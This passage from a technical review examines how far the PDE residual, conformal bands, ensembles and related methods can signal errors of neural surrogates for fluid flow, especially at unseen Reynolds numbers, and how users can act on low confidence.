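If a surrogate predicts 1.03 on the right, r_c becomes 0.05, which shows that the prediction is wrong even when the true value is unknown. If it predicts every u too high by 0.1, r_c stays at zero because the differences between neighbours are unchanged. The momentum residual then changes only where the velocity varies along the x direction.

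Finite differences also amplify rough errors more than smooth ones. A 1% error that rises and falls over four grid cells changes ∂u/∂x about five times as much as one that does so over 32 cells. A prediction can therefore have a large residual because of harmless small-scale noise, or a small residual even though its largest structures are wrong.

The calculation needs only the predicted field, the viscosity and any outside force, so a user can do it for every prediction, at any Reynolds number, without running a solver.

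### A guarantee about the residual

Calibrating a conformal band at a new Reynolds number normally takes solved flows at that Reynolds number. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this by using the residual as the nonconformity score:

1. Choose many starting states at the new Reynolds number.
2. Run the surrogate on each of them, without solving any.
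3. Compute the residual of every prediction, with the difference formulas written as fixed convolution layers.
4. Take the conformal quantile q of the residuals, either separately at each point or for the whole domain at once.
5. For a new prediction from the same population, the residual lies within ±q with probability 1 − α.

The ranking argument applies in full because the calibration cases come from the new regime, but it guarantees coverage of the residual, not the error. Suppose q, the threshold that 90% of residuals fall below, is 0.1 on familiar flows and 1.5 at the new Reynolds number. Coverage is 90% in both cases, even though the predictions have become much worse. Users can compute the residual of any prediction directly, so q only adds a comparison with other predictions from the same regime. The fifteenfold rise in q is a useful warning, but it does not show whether the velocity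 is wrong by 3% or by 45%.

Getting a band around the flow field would require finding every field whose residuals lie within ±q. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, describe this step as an open problem.

Chin uses the residual R differently, to set the shape of an ordinary error band. The score is

|u − û| / (1 + λ|R|)

and the half-width at each point is q(1 + λ|R|). With λ = 5, a point with a residual of 0.2 gets a band twice as wide as a point with no residual. In six tests, which included heat conduction, elastic solids, Darcy flow and decaying vortices at Re 10 to 100, the bands covered 89–91% of the true values against a target of 90%. This is a statement about the solution, but it requires solved calibration cases (200 in each test), so it loses its guarantee at an unseen Reynolds number like any other conformal band. Chin notes that if residual and error are not positively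 correlated, the varying width brings no benefit.

### From residual to error

Numerical analysts have long studied how to bound the error of a computed solution from its residual, a field called a posteriori error estimation. The simplest case is a linear equation Au = f. The residual of a prediction is r = f − Aû, and since f = Au, the error e = u − û satisfies

Ae = r

The prediction's error solves the governing equation with the residual as its source term, so the size of the error depends on how strongly the equation amplifies the residual.

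Take −νu″ = f on a line of length 1, with u = 0 at both ends. An error with the shape sin(nπx) and height a leaves a residual of height νn²π²a. The longest wave, n = 1, leaves the smallest residual for its size, so

‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / (νπ²)

The factor 1/(νπ²) is called the stability constant. With ν = 0.01, a residual of 0.01 means the error is at most 0.1. If the error consists of the tenth wave, though, the same residual means an error of only 0.001. Reducing ν tenfold raises the bound tenfold, to 1.

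Practical bounds add terms for the boundary and the starting state. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) uses estimates of the form

error ≤ C_r × (residual) + C_b × (boundary error) + C_0 × (error in the starting state)

where the constants depend on the equation and the shape of the domain. *Variationally correct operator learning* (2025) trains a neural operator on a residual that is tied to the error in this way, and notes that the constants generally vary with the parameters of the problem. A constant that holds over the training range of a parameter therefore need not hold beyond it.

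For Navier–Stokes flow that changes with time, the difficulty is the growth of errors. If G is the largest strain rate in the flow (how fast it stretches a small parcel of fluid), the size of the velocity error obeys

d‖e‖/dt ≤ G‖e‖ + ‖r‖

so a prediction that starts from the exact state and has a residual of constant size has an error of at most ‖r‖(e^(GT) − 1)/G after a time T. In three-dimensional turbulence, viscosity has to remove energy at the rate U³/L, which requires strain rates of about (U/L)√Re. Over a time L/U, the factor e^(GT) is then about 22,000 at Re 100 and 10⁴³ at Re 10,000. Real errors grow far more slowly and stop growing once they are as large as the flow's own fluctuations, so the bound is true but useless. The bound in *WAN3DNS* (2025), a study of networks trained directly on the three-dimensional equations, likewise contains a constant that depends on the velocity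 gradients.

Bounds of this kind work best where viscosity dominates. *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025) develops numerical methods for estimating the constants in the bounds for physics-informed neural networks, which train on the equations of a single problem. It applies these methods to Stokes flow, the limit of very low Reynolds number. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, study elliptic equations, the class that includes Darcy flow. They split the error into waves and derive a diagnostic that needs no reference solution. The diagnostic predicted the error consistently when the input contained a different mix of waves or waves beyond the range seen in training, while single global measures could mislead.

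A user who wants only the drag can replace the worst-case constant with a weight for each cell. If drag is a weighted sum jᵀu of the field values, one solves the adjoint equation Aᵀz = j, and then

true drag − predicted drag = jᵀe = zᵀr

The weight zᵢ is the change in drag that a unit of residual in cell i causes. A large residual far downstream may therefore affect the drag much less than a small one near the nose. Roland Becker and Rolf Rannacher set out this method for conventional solvers in 2001. It requires solving a linear system as large as the flow problem, and for Navier–Stokes it is only approximate because A then depends on the flow.

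Singh and colleagues solve such a linearised equation to estimate the whole error field, which they use to correct their Bayesian operators. The estimate is one step of Newton's method, so it is accurate only if the prediction is close to the solution. For the equation u² = 1 and a prediction of 0.98, the step gives an error of (1 − 0.98²)/(2 × 0.98) = 0.0202, and the true error is 0.0200. For a prediction of 0.60, it gives 0.53, and the true error is 0.40. Errors of 40% are typical when the Reynolds number changes tenfold.

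### Ranking airfoil predictions by their residual

Even without a usable bound, larger residuals may go with larger errors. Jabbary and Ghanavati tested this on AirfRANS, the airfoil benchmark with a Reynolds split. They interpolated each predicted field onto a 128 × 128 grid and computed the residuals of the steady RANS equations, which have the form above with ν replaced by ν + ν_t. The eddy viscosity ν_t represents turbulent mixing, and the surrogate predicts it along with velocity and pressure. They scored each case by its average residual over the field. The check took 1.1 milliseconds per case on one processor thread, compared with 3.8 seconds for the prediction.

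The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between this score and the true error. MeshGraphNet passes messages between neighbouring mesh points. The "corrector" is a second network, trained on solver data, that adjusts the field predicted by the first network.

| Surrogate | Familiar flows | Unseen Reynolds numbers | Unseen angles of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transolver | 0.61 | – | – |
| MeshGraphNet | 0.85 | – | – |
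| FNO | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| FNO with corrector | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The correlation is positive throughout. For Transolver, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.67 over five training runs. It is high for MeshGraphNet partly because that model's errors vary widely, which makes them easier to rank.

All the results on unseen conditions come from the FNO, whose mean squared error in streamwise velocity on familiar flows was about 29 times Transolver's. The rank correlation of 0.75 on the Reynolds split may also reflect only the difference between its two test ranges, 2–3 million and 5–6 million, since residuals grow with the square of the speed. If one range had all the larger errors and all the larger residuals, and the order within each range were random, the correlation would be about 0.75 for two groups of equal size. A single correlation over all the cases therefore cannot show whether residuals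 also rank the errors of flows at the same Reynolds number.

The drop to 0.31 at unseen angles of attack is a more serious problem, because a user cannot know beforehand which kind of shift will make the signal unreliable. The corrector restored the correlation to 0.75. But on familiar flows it more than doubled the mean squared error in vertical velocity and raised that in pressure by 57%, so part of its better ranking may come from larger errors.

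Training on the residual also seems to make it a weaker check. The FNO in the table was trained with the equations in its loss, and its correlation on familiar flows was 0.40, compared with 0.61 when it was trained without them.

A second dataset, DeepCFD, contains laminar flow past circles, squares and other blunt shapes. Laminar flow has no eddy viscosity, so the residual is that of the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. When the largest shapes were held out of training, the correlation for an FNO averaged 0.77 over three runs, ranging from 0.66 to 0.93.

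A user wants to know which predictions to discard. Jabbary and Ghanavati scored 200 familiar airfoils, using the mean of five Transolvers as the prediction.

| Signal | AUROC for the worst tenth of cases | Share of the possible gain from discarding a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.87 | 67% |
| Ensemble spread | 0.89 | – |
| Both, combined by rank | 0.91 | 91% |

The "possible gain" is the fall in average error if the user could discard the tenth of predictions with the largest actual errors. With the combined signal, the average relative error fell only from 0.40% to 0.35%. The residual provides most of this reduction with almost no extra computation, while running five networks took 10.1 seconds per case.

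The residual is much less useful for locating errors within a field. The rank correlation between residual and error over the cells of one field was 0.17 and rose to 0.32 after averaging over patches of 16 × 16 cells.

The same group also ran the airfoil-trained Transolver on a circular cylinder. The predicted flow was visibly wrong and did not stop at the cylinder's surface. Away from the body, the residual, divided by the square of the inflow speed, was about seven times higher than on well-predicted airfoils. The residual was also high near the cylinder, but it is high near well-predicted airfoils too, so only its overall size distinguished the unfamiliar shape. This is a single example, and no true solution was available for comparison.

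### Bands from dropout and from five networks

NeuroForge takes its error bands from the spread of the networks' predictions, not from the residual of the governing equations, and scales them by conformal calibration. On Transolver, with 100 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, both sources of spread gave valid bands for pressure.

| Spread from | Coverage | Quantile q |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, rate 5% | 90.2% | about 1,600,000,000 |
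| Five networks | 91.5% | 2.35 |

The quantile is enormous because dropout hardly changed Transolver's output. The estimated deviation was practically zero everywhere, so calibration had to multiply it by more than a billion to match the size of the errors, which made the band nearly constant in width. With five networks, calibration multiplied the raw spread by only q = 2.35, and the band's width varied with the error. Using two of the five networks raised q to 9.98 and using three raised it to 3.74, while coverage stayed between 90.5% and 91.5%.

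The test under shift used a different model, an FNO with dropout, whose spread did vary. After calibration on AirfRANS's full split, its bands covered 91–94% of the values on the Reynolds test cases and 90–92% on the angle-of-attack cases. Jabbary and Ghanavati attribute this coverage to the dropout spread, which grew on the shifted flows, but they don't claim that it is guaranteed. The shift was also milder than it sounds, because the full split covers the dataset's whole range, so the calibration cases already included flows at the test Reynolds numbers.

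### The residual of the true flow is not zero

All the arguments so far assume that the true solution has a residual of zero. On a computer this is seldom exact. Let r* be the residual that the grid formulas give for the true field, and e the error of the prediction, now measured as prediction minus truth. For small errors,

residual of the prediction ≈ r* + Le

where L is the matrix that describes how the residual responds to small changes in the field. Jabbary and Ghanavati call r* the residual floor. Suppose that there is just one number to predict, with L = 10 and r* = 0.2.

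| Error e | Residual |
|---|---|
| −0.40 | −3.8 |
| −0.04 | −0.2 |
| −0.02 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 4.2 |

Large errors give large residuals, so the residual separates bad predictions from good ones. But the perfect prediction has as large a residual as one that is off by 0.04, and a prediction that is off by 0.02 has the smallest residual. In general, the field that minimises the linearised residual differs from the truth by L⁺r*, where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L. This difference can be as large as ‖r*‖/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value of L. The factor 1/σ_min is the same amplification as in the stability constant.

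On the 200 AirfRANS test cases, the solver's fields had an average residual of 0.19. A uniform stream that ignores the airfoil has a residual of exactly zero because all its differences vanish, so a lower residual on this grid does not necessarily mean a more accurate flow. In 160 of the 200 cases, a dropout FNO's prediction had a smaller residual than the solver's field, probably because the FNO's fields were too smooth.

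Adding a penalty for slip along the wall does not fix the problem here, whatever its weight. The boundary layer is thinner than a grid cell, so even the true field has some velocity next to the wall once interpolated, and it violates the no-slip condition slightly more than the uniform stream does.

A finer reference solution has a smaller residual. *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator* (Mou, Ammons and colleagues, 2026) reports a residual of about 0.00001 for its reference solutions of standing water waves, hundreds of times below that of the network's predictions. The time between frames matters as much as the grid. In the periodic box at ν = 0.001, viscosity damps wave 12 at a rate of 5.7 per time unit. With frames one time unit apart, the difference between the previous and next frames gives an estimated rate of 147, so even an exact solution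 would appear to violate the equations badly.

If the residual floor is known, it can be subtracted. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) compares the error with the square root of η² − η_h², where η is the residual of the prediction and η_h, the floor, is the residual of the finite-element solution. Without the subtraction, the ratio of error to residual tends to zero as predictions become more accurate, because the error vanishes and the residual does not. The correction requires the finite-element solution for the same case, so it can be used to validate a surrogate but not to check a new prediction.

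### Errors that leave no trace

Some errors don't change the residual. The momentum equations depend only on pressure differences, so adding a constant to the pressure everywhere has no effect. The RANS check has three equations for four predicted fields, so it cannot detect some errors in the eddy viscosity. NeuroForge also sets the residual to zero in the cells next to the wall, where the finite differences would reach into the solid.

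A predicted field can also satisfy the equations but be the solution to a different problem. If a user raises the inflow speed to reach Re 6 million, a surrogate trained only up to 5 million might return the flow at 5 million, with velocities 17% too low everywhere. Away from the wall, that field satisfies the momentum equations almost perfectly. Only a check of the inflow condition would catch the error.

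A surrogate trained on steady cylinder wakes could return a steady wake at Re 100, where the real wake sheds vortices. The equations still have a steady solution at this Reynolds number, but it is unstable. A prediction close to this solution would have a residual near zero, even though the steady wake would not appear in an experiment.

Mou and colleagues measured how much the residual and the error can differ. They trained an FNO on standing waves in a fluid without viscosity, withholding one end of the range at a time.

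| Withheld waves | Growth of the error in surface height | Growth of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest, with the sharpest crests | 5.3-fold | 1.05-fold |
| Smallest, almost flat | 17-fold | 10.6-fold |

On the steep waves, the network rounded off the crests, but the residual barely changed. The errors were confined to a small region around the crest and a short time, so they probably added little to an average over the whole wave. On the small waves, the residual rose clearly, but the error had grown only relative to the size of the waves and was no larger in absolute terms than on familiar ones. The residual therefore failed to detect the errors on steep waves, which an engineer would be more likely to care about. Mou and colleagues also applied the network to waves steeper than any for which they had solver solutions. The residuals stayed near their usual level, but the researchers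 rightly decline to treat this as evidence that the predictions are correct.

### What changes as Re rises

Most of these problems get worse at higher Reynolds numbers, because the smallest structures shrink and differences between grid points capture them less well. The difference formula gives 97% of the true slope for a wave 16 cells long, 90% for one 8 cells long, and only 64% for one 4 cells long. If the grid stays the same while Re rises, the floor r* grows even for a perfect prediction, so the residual can rise when the error does not.

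At the same time, the viscous term becomes harder to detect in the residual. On AirfRANS, for structures the size of the wing, it is about a millionth of the inertial term, even with the eddy viscosity included. Nearly all the influence of the Reynolds number lies in the wake and in a thin layer at the wall. That layer is thinner than a cell on NeuroForge's grid, and the residual excludes the cells next to the wall. The residual therefore checks the flow least where it responds most to a change in Re. The grid also makes drag estimates inaccurate. Drag computed from values sampled one and a half cells from the surface was wrong by about eleven times its true value on average, although the ranking of airfoils by drag was still fairly good.

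Turbulence closures add another error. On AirfRANS, the eddy viscosity makes up about 84% of the total viscosity, and the surrogate predicts it. If that prediction is poor, the check uses the wrong equation. The FNO predicted eddy viscosity almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), but MeshGraphNet did so only moderately well (0.67 to 0.70). NeuroForge also leaves out a term for how the eddy viscosity varies in space. A residual of zero would mean only that the field solves the RANS equations with the predicted eddy viscosity, which is a model of the real turbulence.

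### Why lowering the residual did not lower the error

Even when the residual shows that a field is wrong, NeuroForge's results are evidence against repairing the field by changing it until the residual falls. The corrector refines the field in repeated steps, and Jabbary and Ghanavati recorded both the residual and the error for one trained FNO.

| Correction steps | Mean squared error, streamwise velocity | Residual |
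|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 2.58 | 0.62 |

The error fell by about 40% while the residual rose fivefold. The corrector had learned to move predictions towards the solver's fields, which have a nonzero residual, so the residual of an over-smooth prediction has to rise as the prediction improves. The sweep covers one network and does not minimise the residual. Training the FNO with the equations in its loss is a more direct test. With the equations, its mean squared error in streamwise velocity was 3.48, compared with 2.00 without them, but its error in surface pressure was half as large.

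The corrector lowered Transolver's mean squared errors by 8% and 21% in the two velocity components and by 25% in the pressure. The corrector takes the residual as an input, but a copy trained with that input set to zero did slightly better in all five runs, so the gain came from the solver data.

Using the residual in correction did work in NeuroForge, which accepts a step only if the residual does not rise, and otherwise halves the step up to four times. On Transolver, it found an acceptable step in 99.8% of cases, and that step lowered the true error in 89% of them, by a median of 5.8%. A network trained on solver data set the direction of the step, and the residual only limited its length.

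Any correction also changes the errors that a conformal band must cover. In a small test with 15 calibration and 15 test cases, a dropout FNO's band for vertical velocity covered 90% of the values before correction and 82% after. Recalibrating on the corrected fields raised coverage to 89%.

Correcting a prediction by its residual works when the true solution's own residual is close to zero. Jabbary and Ghanavati cite PhysicsCorrect as an example, in which Xinquan Huang and Paris Perdikaris solve a linearised equation for the error after every step of a rollout and report errors up to a hundred times smaller. Their flows change with time on a grid that resolves them, so the true solution nearly satisfies the discrete equations. Prashant Jha's corrector works on steady problems for which theory ties the residual to the error. OmniFluids, which trains on the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations,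 also gained accuracy beyond its training range. After a tenfold rise in Re, correction may fail because the old grid no longer resolves the flow or because the prediction is too far from the solution for a linearised equation to hold.

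## What should a user do when confidence is low?

A confidence signal is useful only if it changes what the user does next. In a design search, it can keep the search near shapes that the surrogate predicts well. In a digital twin (a model that tracks a particular machine as it operates), it can trigger a solver run before errors build up. In flow control, it can set a safety margin. These responses all use solver time or reduce performance, by an amount that depends mainly on how often the signal triggers them.

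### Sending doubtful cases to the solver

Selective prediction means that the user accepts the surrogate's answer only when the stated uncertainty is below a threshold, and runs the solver otherwise. If the surrogate is S times faster than the solver, the uncertainty estimate takes K passes and a share f of cases goes to the solver, then

speedup = 1 / (K/S + f)

If one network is 1,000 times faster than the solver (S = 1,000), an ensemble of five that sends 10% of cases to the solver gives a speedup of 1/(0.005 + 0.1), or 9.5. A single network would raise this only to 9.9. The table also includes a surrogate 16 times faster than the solver, like the fastest one on the cylinder wakes of Platenburg and colleagues.

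| Share of cases sent to the solver | Speedup, S = 1,000 | Speedup, S = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 67 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

For the fast surrogate, the rejection rate determines almost everything. For the slower one, the ensemble itself uses up most of the gain.

The gain in accuracy from sending doubtful cases to the solver depends on how uneven the errors are. If 90 of 100 cases have an error of 2% and the other ten have 40%, the average is 5.8%. Sending ten random cases to the solver lowers the average to 5.2%, counting solved cases as exact. Choosing the ten with a signal that identifies eight of the bad cases lowers it to 2.6%. Familiar flows may have few bad cases, which is why discarding the most doubtful tenth of Jabbary and Ghanavati's airfoils lowered the average error only from 0.40% to 0.35%.

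A developer normally sets the threshold on familiar flows, for example so that it rejects 5% of them. At an unseen Reynolds number, a working uncertainty signal would reject nearly every case, and the speedup would disappear. If the surrogate still gives a speedup after a tenfold step in Re, the signal may be missing errors, unless solver runs have confirmed that the surrogate extrapolates.

### Calling the solver during a rollout

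For flows that change in time, the user can switch to the solver for part of a simulation. Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, do this with the PDE residual as the alarm. At each step t they divide the size of the residual by the size of the solution to get r, and update a running average:

η(t) = a r(t) + (1 − a) η(t − 1)

When η exceeds a threshold, the solver replaces the surrogate for a fixed number of steps, and then the surrogate resumes. The threshold falls with time because the solutions in the study decay, so an error of a given size matters more later.

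The two-dimensional Navier–Stokes test used a 256 × 256 grid at a viscosity of 0.001. The surrogate was a Fourier neural operator with a built-in numerical time-stepping scheme. It was trained on times up to 7.5 and run to 15.

| Method | Time for one simulation |
|---|---|
| Solver | 1,488 s |
| Surrogate alone | 0.9 s |
| Hybrid | 817 s |

The hybrid was 1.8 times faster than the solver, about the same speedup selective prediction would give with a 55% rejection rate. Lowering the threshold faster increased the reduction in the surrogate's error from 67%, with two solver calls, to 91%, with four. Roy and colleagues report speedups of up to two to three times and peak errors 30–70% lower than the surrogate's for all the equations except the one-dimensional one, where the hybrid was no faster than the solver.

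They also report that η correlates with the true error at 0.95 or more in most tests, when a is well chosen. This does not show that η can distinguish a good simulation from a bad one, because they compute the correlation over the time steps of one simulation, and both quantities rise with time. Even t and t² correlate at 0.97 over an interval that starts at zero. In the Navier–Stokes test a was 0.001, so over 150 steps η is almost a running total of the residuals, and it would rise whether or not the surrogate was accurate.

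Switching to the solver also does not remove the existing error, because the solver starts from the surrogate's imperfect state. Roy and colleagues assume that the equation itself shrinks errors at some rate λ, so that they fade while the solver adds no new ones. In their periodic box, viscosity alone would shrink an error in the longest wave by 26% over 7.5 time units. At a viscosity ten times lower, it would shrink the same error by only 3%, and in a turbulent flow the nonlinear term makes errors grow. A solver that takes over late would then accurately compute the wrong flow. Roy and colleagues expect the alarm to fire more often under unfamiliar conditions, but they tested extrapolation only in time, at a fixed viscosity, and left chaotic systems to later work.

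### Why a design search finds the surrogate's mistakes

A search for the lowest predicted drag favours shapes whose drag the surrogate underestimates, and a few unfamiliar shapes are enough to distort the result. Suppose 1,000 candidate shapes all have the same true drag. The surrogate's standard error is 2% for 950 of them and 10% for the other 50, which lie outside the training data. The lowest of the 950 predictions will on average be about 6.5% too low, and the lowest of the 50 about 22.5% too low, so the search will almost always choose one of the 50.

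The first figure is a problem even without any unfamiliar shapes. A valid 90% conformal interval for the 950 would be ±3.3%, but it would miss the winner's true drag nearly every time because the guarantee holds for a shape drawn at random, not one chosen by an optimiser. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes this effect as a shift in the distribution of queries towards designs that are rare or absent in the training data.

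Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) found signs that a design search can exploit a surrogate's errors in *ShapeBench*, a benchmark of 103 aerodynamic design tasks. On airfoils, the surrogate NeuralFoil has an average drag error, relative to the conventional program XFOIL, of 0.37% where the flow stays attached and 2.0% after stall. But the two programs differed by about 9% for the airfoil with the best lift-to-drag ratio, and by up to 18% for some of the shapes that the search explored. They attribute this to the ratio, which magnifies errors, and to designs at the edge of the region where NeuralFoil is confident. When the airfoil had to perform well at several flight conditions, the gap was at most 2.7%, perhaps because a design can seldom exploit errors at all of them at once.

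In the car task, every optimiser produced shapes with very low predicted drag but visibly unrealistic, drooping rears. The benchmark has no solver for this task, so the evidence that the optimisers exploited errors in the surrogate comes from the shapes and automatic plausibility checks.

### Keeping the search where the surrogate works

The simplest defence is to add a multiple of the stated uncertainty σ to the predicted drag. For the example above, the table shows the lowest score in each group, relative to the true drag, with a penalty of 3σ.

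| Score | 950 familiar shapes | 50 unfamiliar shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted drag | −6.5% | −22.5% |
| With 3σ added, σ correct | −0.5% | +7.5% |
| With 3σ added, σ half the true size on unfamiliar shapes | −0.5% | −7.5% |

The search stays among the familiar shapes when the uncertainties are correct, but leaves them again if σ grows only half as much as it should. The growth ratio therefore matters more here than calibration on familiar cases.

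Patel and Tewari use their conformal sets in a related way, choosing the design with the best worst-case outcome within the set. They report a significant improvement on distinguishing quantum states, a problem very different from choosing a wing.

Other methods limit the search directly. The glider study measures how far a candidate is from its 20 nearest training designs and rejects it if that distance exceeds a threshold set on calibration data. It then uses 60 further simulations to check whether its limits are strict enough. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) optimises an aircraft's shape together with its manoeuvres, so the flight conditions change with the design. It gives the surrogate a validity score that decreases with distance from the training data, and requires a sufficient score only near the conditions that the current manoeuvres pass through.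 Requiring this at every possible condition would reject good designs because of conditions they never meet.

These limits also exclude good designs that happen to be new. A designer who wants those has to extend the training data.

### Simulating the doubtful cases

Active learning uses the uncertainty estimates to choose which simulations to run next. The developer trains the surrogate on a small set, estimates its uncertainty on a large pool of unsolved cases, solves a batch of the most uncertain ones, adds them to the training set and retrains.

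*Active Learning for Neural PDE Solvers* (Musekamp, Kalimuthu and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing each batch of new training simulations on six problems, from the one-dimensional Burgers equation to three-dimensional compressible Navier–Stokes flow. Each batch was chosen from a pool, usually of 100,000 candidates, and doubled the size of the training set. The uncertainty estimates came from the disagreement between two networks trained from different random starts.

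The best methods reduced the average error by up to 71% compared with random sampling. On Burgers and on an equation that combines several types of wave and diffusion, they matched random sampling's error with a quarter of the data. The largest errors fell throughout, but the median error sometimes rose. On compressible Navier–Stokes, the problem closest to an engineering flow, the methods did not significantly help the main model, a U-Net, but did help an FNO and another network in two dimensions.

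Adding only the most uncertain cases to the training set did worse than random sampling on some equations, because such cases tend to resemble one another. Sampling cases with probability proportional to a power of their uncertainty works better. NVIDIA also recommends mixing uncertain cases with random ones to keep the training set representative.

The evidence on choosing cases by their PDE residual is mixed. *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* (2026) argues that the residual is a natural score because it identifies the least physical predictions. But when Musekamp and colleagues scored cases with a residual-based loss on Burgers' equation, this did no better than random sampling, though the gap of 0.05 time units between their frames may have distorted the residuals. Scoring by the true error instead would require solving every candidate case. *Synthetic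 Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling* (2026) includes a true-error score among the strategies it compares for blood flow in the aorta, where it can serve as a reference but saves no simulations.

Musekamp and colleagues drew the pool of candidate simulations and the test cases from the same distribution. Active learning can pick only from the pool, so if the pool has no cases at Re 10,000, none will be simulated, even if the surrogate would be very uncertain there. A user who already knows the target Reynolds number can simulate a few cases at that value without using uncertainty estimates to select it.

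A design search shows where training data are missing. Kou, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient neural topology optimization via active learning for enhancing turbulent mass transfer*, looked for the arrangement of solid blocks in a channel that best mixes a dye into water at a low pressure drop. The optimal channels had pressure drops of about 0.001 to 0.003 in the study's units, while most training cases lay between 0.004 and 0.005, so the surrogate was least accurate for the best designs. Twice, they simulated channels with randomly shaped blocks in the positions the search had chosen, added these to the training data, retrained the surrogate and searched again.

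The whole procedure took 43.5 hours for 27 combinations of inlet speed and design goal, including 19.5 hours for the two extra rounds. Kou and colleagues estimated that the conventional method would take 1,080 hours, based on 27 runs at a typical 40 hours each. In an experiment at one inlet speed, the optimised channel mixed the dye about 37% more evenly than the empty one.

Their surrogate also extrapolated slightly beyond its training range in Reynolds number, which varies with inlet speed in a fixed channel. They trained it on speeds of 0.1 to 0.9 m/s, and its errors stayed below 5% in a test at 0.05 and 0.95 m/s.

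A case further from the training data needs more new data. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) puts a gate in front of a surrogate for car drag. On a sedan from outside the training families, the surrogate's average error was 14.9%, and its squared error was 19 times that of guessing the mean drag every time. The gate triggered fine-tuning on 120 new simulations, and the developers then checked the optimised designs with a solver.

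### Correcting the field with a conservation law

If the total amount of some quantity is known, the user can adjust a prediction until it has the right total. The uncertainty estimate decides where the adjustment goes. Mouli and colleagues call this Operator-ProbConserv. With μ for the predicted field, Σ for its covariance and Gu = b for the conservation law, the corrected field is

μ_new = μ − ΣGᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(Gμ − b)

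For a single total over equal cells with independent errors, the excess is divided among the cells in proportion to their variances σ². If nine cells have σ = 1% and a tenth has 3%, the tenth receives half of the correction and each of the others receives an eighteenth.

The tests used the one-dimensional porous-medium family of equations, with parameters outside the training range. With uncertainties from DiverseNO, which uses multiple output heads in place of an ensemble, the correction improved accuracy by up to 34%. With uncertainties from a network that predicts its own variance, it raised the mean squared error by 1,300% on the porous medium equation and by 31% on the Stefan problem, both at the smallest shift. The correction made the total exactly right in every case, because the formula enforces it regardless of the uncertainties. The formula also always lowers the stated variance,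 even when it makes the predicted field less accurate.

At the largest shifts on the two harder equations, errors stayed high for every method. Matching a single total cannot repair a field that is wrong in thousands of places. The same limit would apply to a vorticity field at an unseen Reynolds number, because a misplaced vortex leaves the total vorticity unchanged. Conserving volume in every cell would not help either, since a misplaced vortex can also meet that constraint.

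### Control with a safety margin

A controller may have no time to call a solver, so it has to allow for the surrogate's error in advance. Hu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertain to Safe*, train a diffusion model on recorded simulations to generate a sequence of control actions together with the flow it would cause. Each flow has a safety score s that must stay below a limit s₀. From calibration cases they compute a conformal quantile Q of the error in the predicted score, and then steer the model towards sequences with

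predicted s + Q ≤ s₀

In the fluid test, the controller pushes smoke through a two-dimensional domain by acting only on the domain's outer region. The aim is to bring as much smoke as possible to a target exit, with at most 10% passing through a hazardous zone. More than half of the training examples exceeded that limit.

| Method | Smoke reaching the target | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the recorded data | 71% | 88% |
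| Imitation of the safe recordings only | 25% | 8% |
| Best-known transformer method (CDT) | 70% | 30% |
| Diffusion planner (TREBI) | 70% | 18% |
| Hu and colleagues, without Q | 64% | 12% |
| Hu and colleagues | 35% | 0% |

The margin removed the unsafe runs and nearly halved the smoke delivered. All the published rates are even percentages, which suggests 50 test runs. Zero failures in 50 runs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

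Hu and colleagues reweight the calibration cases because those cases use recorded controls, while the new cases use controls the model generates. They approximate the weights by assuming that the trained model closely reproduces the distribution of its training data. This reweighting addresses a shift in the control actions, but it would not cover a change of Reynolds number, because the recordings contain no errors at the new Reynolds number to calibrate on.

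### What standards and software ask of the user

Engineering bodies wrote most of their rules on simulation for conventional solvers. Under ASME's V&V 40 standard (2018), for models of medical devices, developers define the model's intended use and provide more evidence the more a decision depends on the model and the worse a mistake would be. The US Food and Drug Administration adopted a similar approach in its 2023 guidance, but excluded standalone machine-learned models. The US nuclear regulator's guide on accident analysis (Regulatory Guide 1.203, 2005) covers whether results from small test facilities apply to a full-size plant, which depends partly on Reynolds number. The European aviation regulator's 2024 concept paper covers machine learning in aviation generally, not flow surrogates in particular. Under its approach, developers define the conditions in which a model may operate and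 monitor whether its inputs stay within them.

Under rules of this kind, a narrow error bar at a Reynolds number beyond the validation data would probably not count as validation, so the developer would need solver runs or experiments there.

In its documentation, NVIDIA marks parts of its uncertainty tools as experimental and subject to change. It describes three checks that complement one another because they fail in different ways: an input screen before the prediction, the model's own variance, and the PDE residual afterwards. It cautions that a low residual does not prove a prediction right. NVIDIA also warns that calibration and error ranking can be best at different points in training, and that both can get worse while the training loss still improves. The network with the lowest loss may therefore not have the best uncertainty estimates, so developers should choose the saved version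 by the measure that matters for the intended use.
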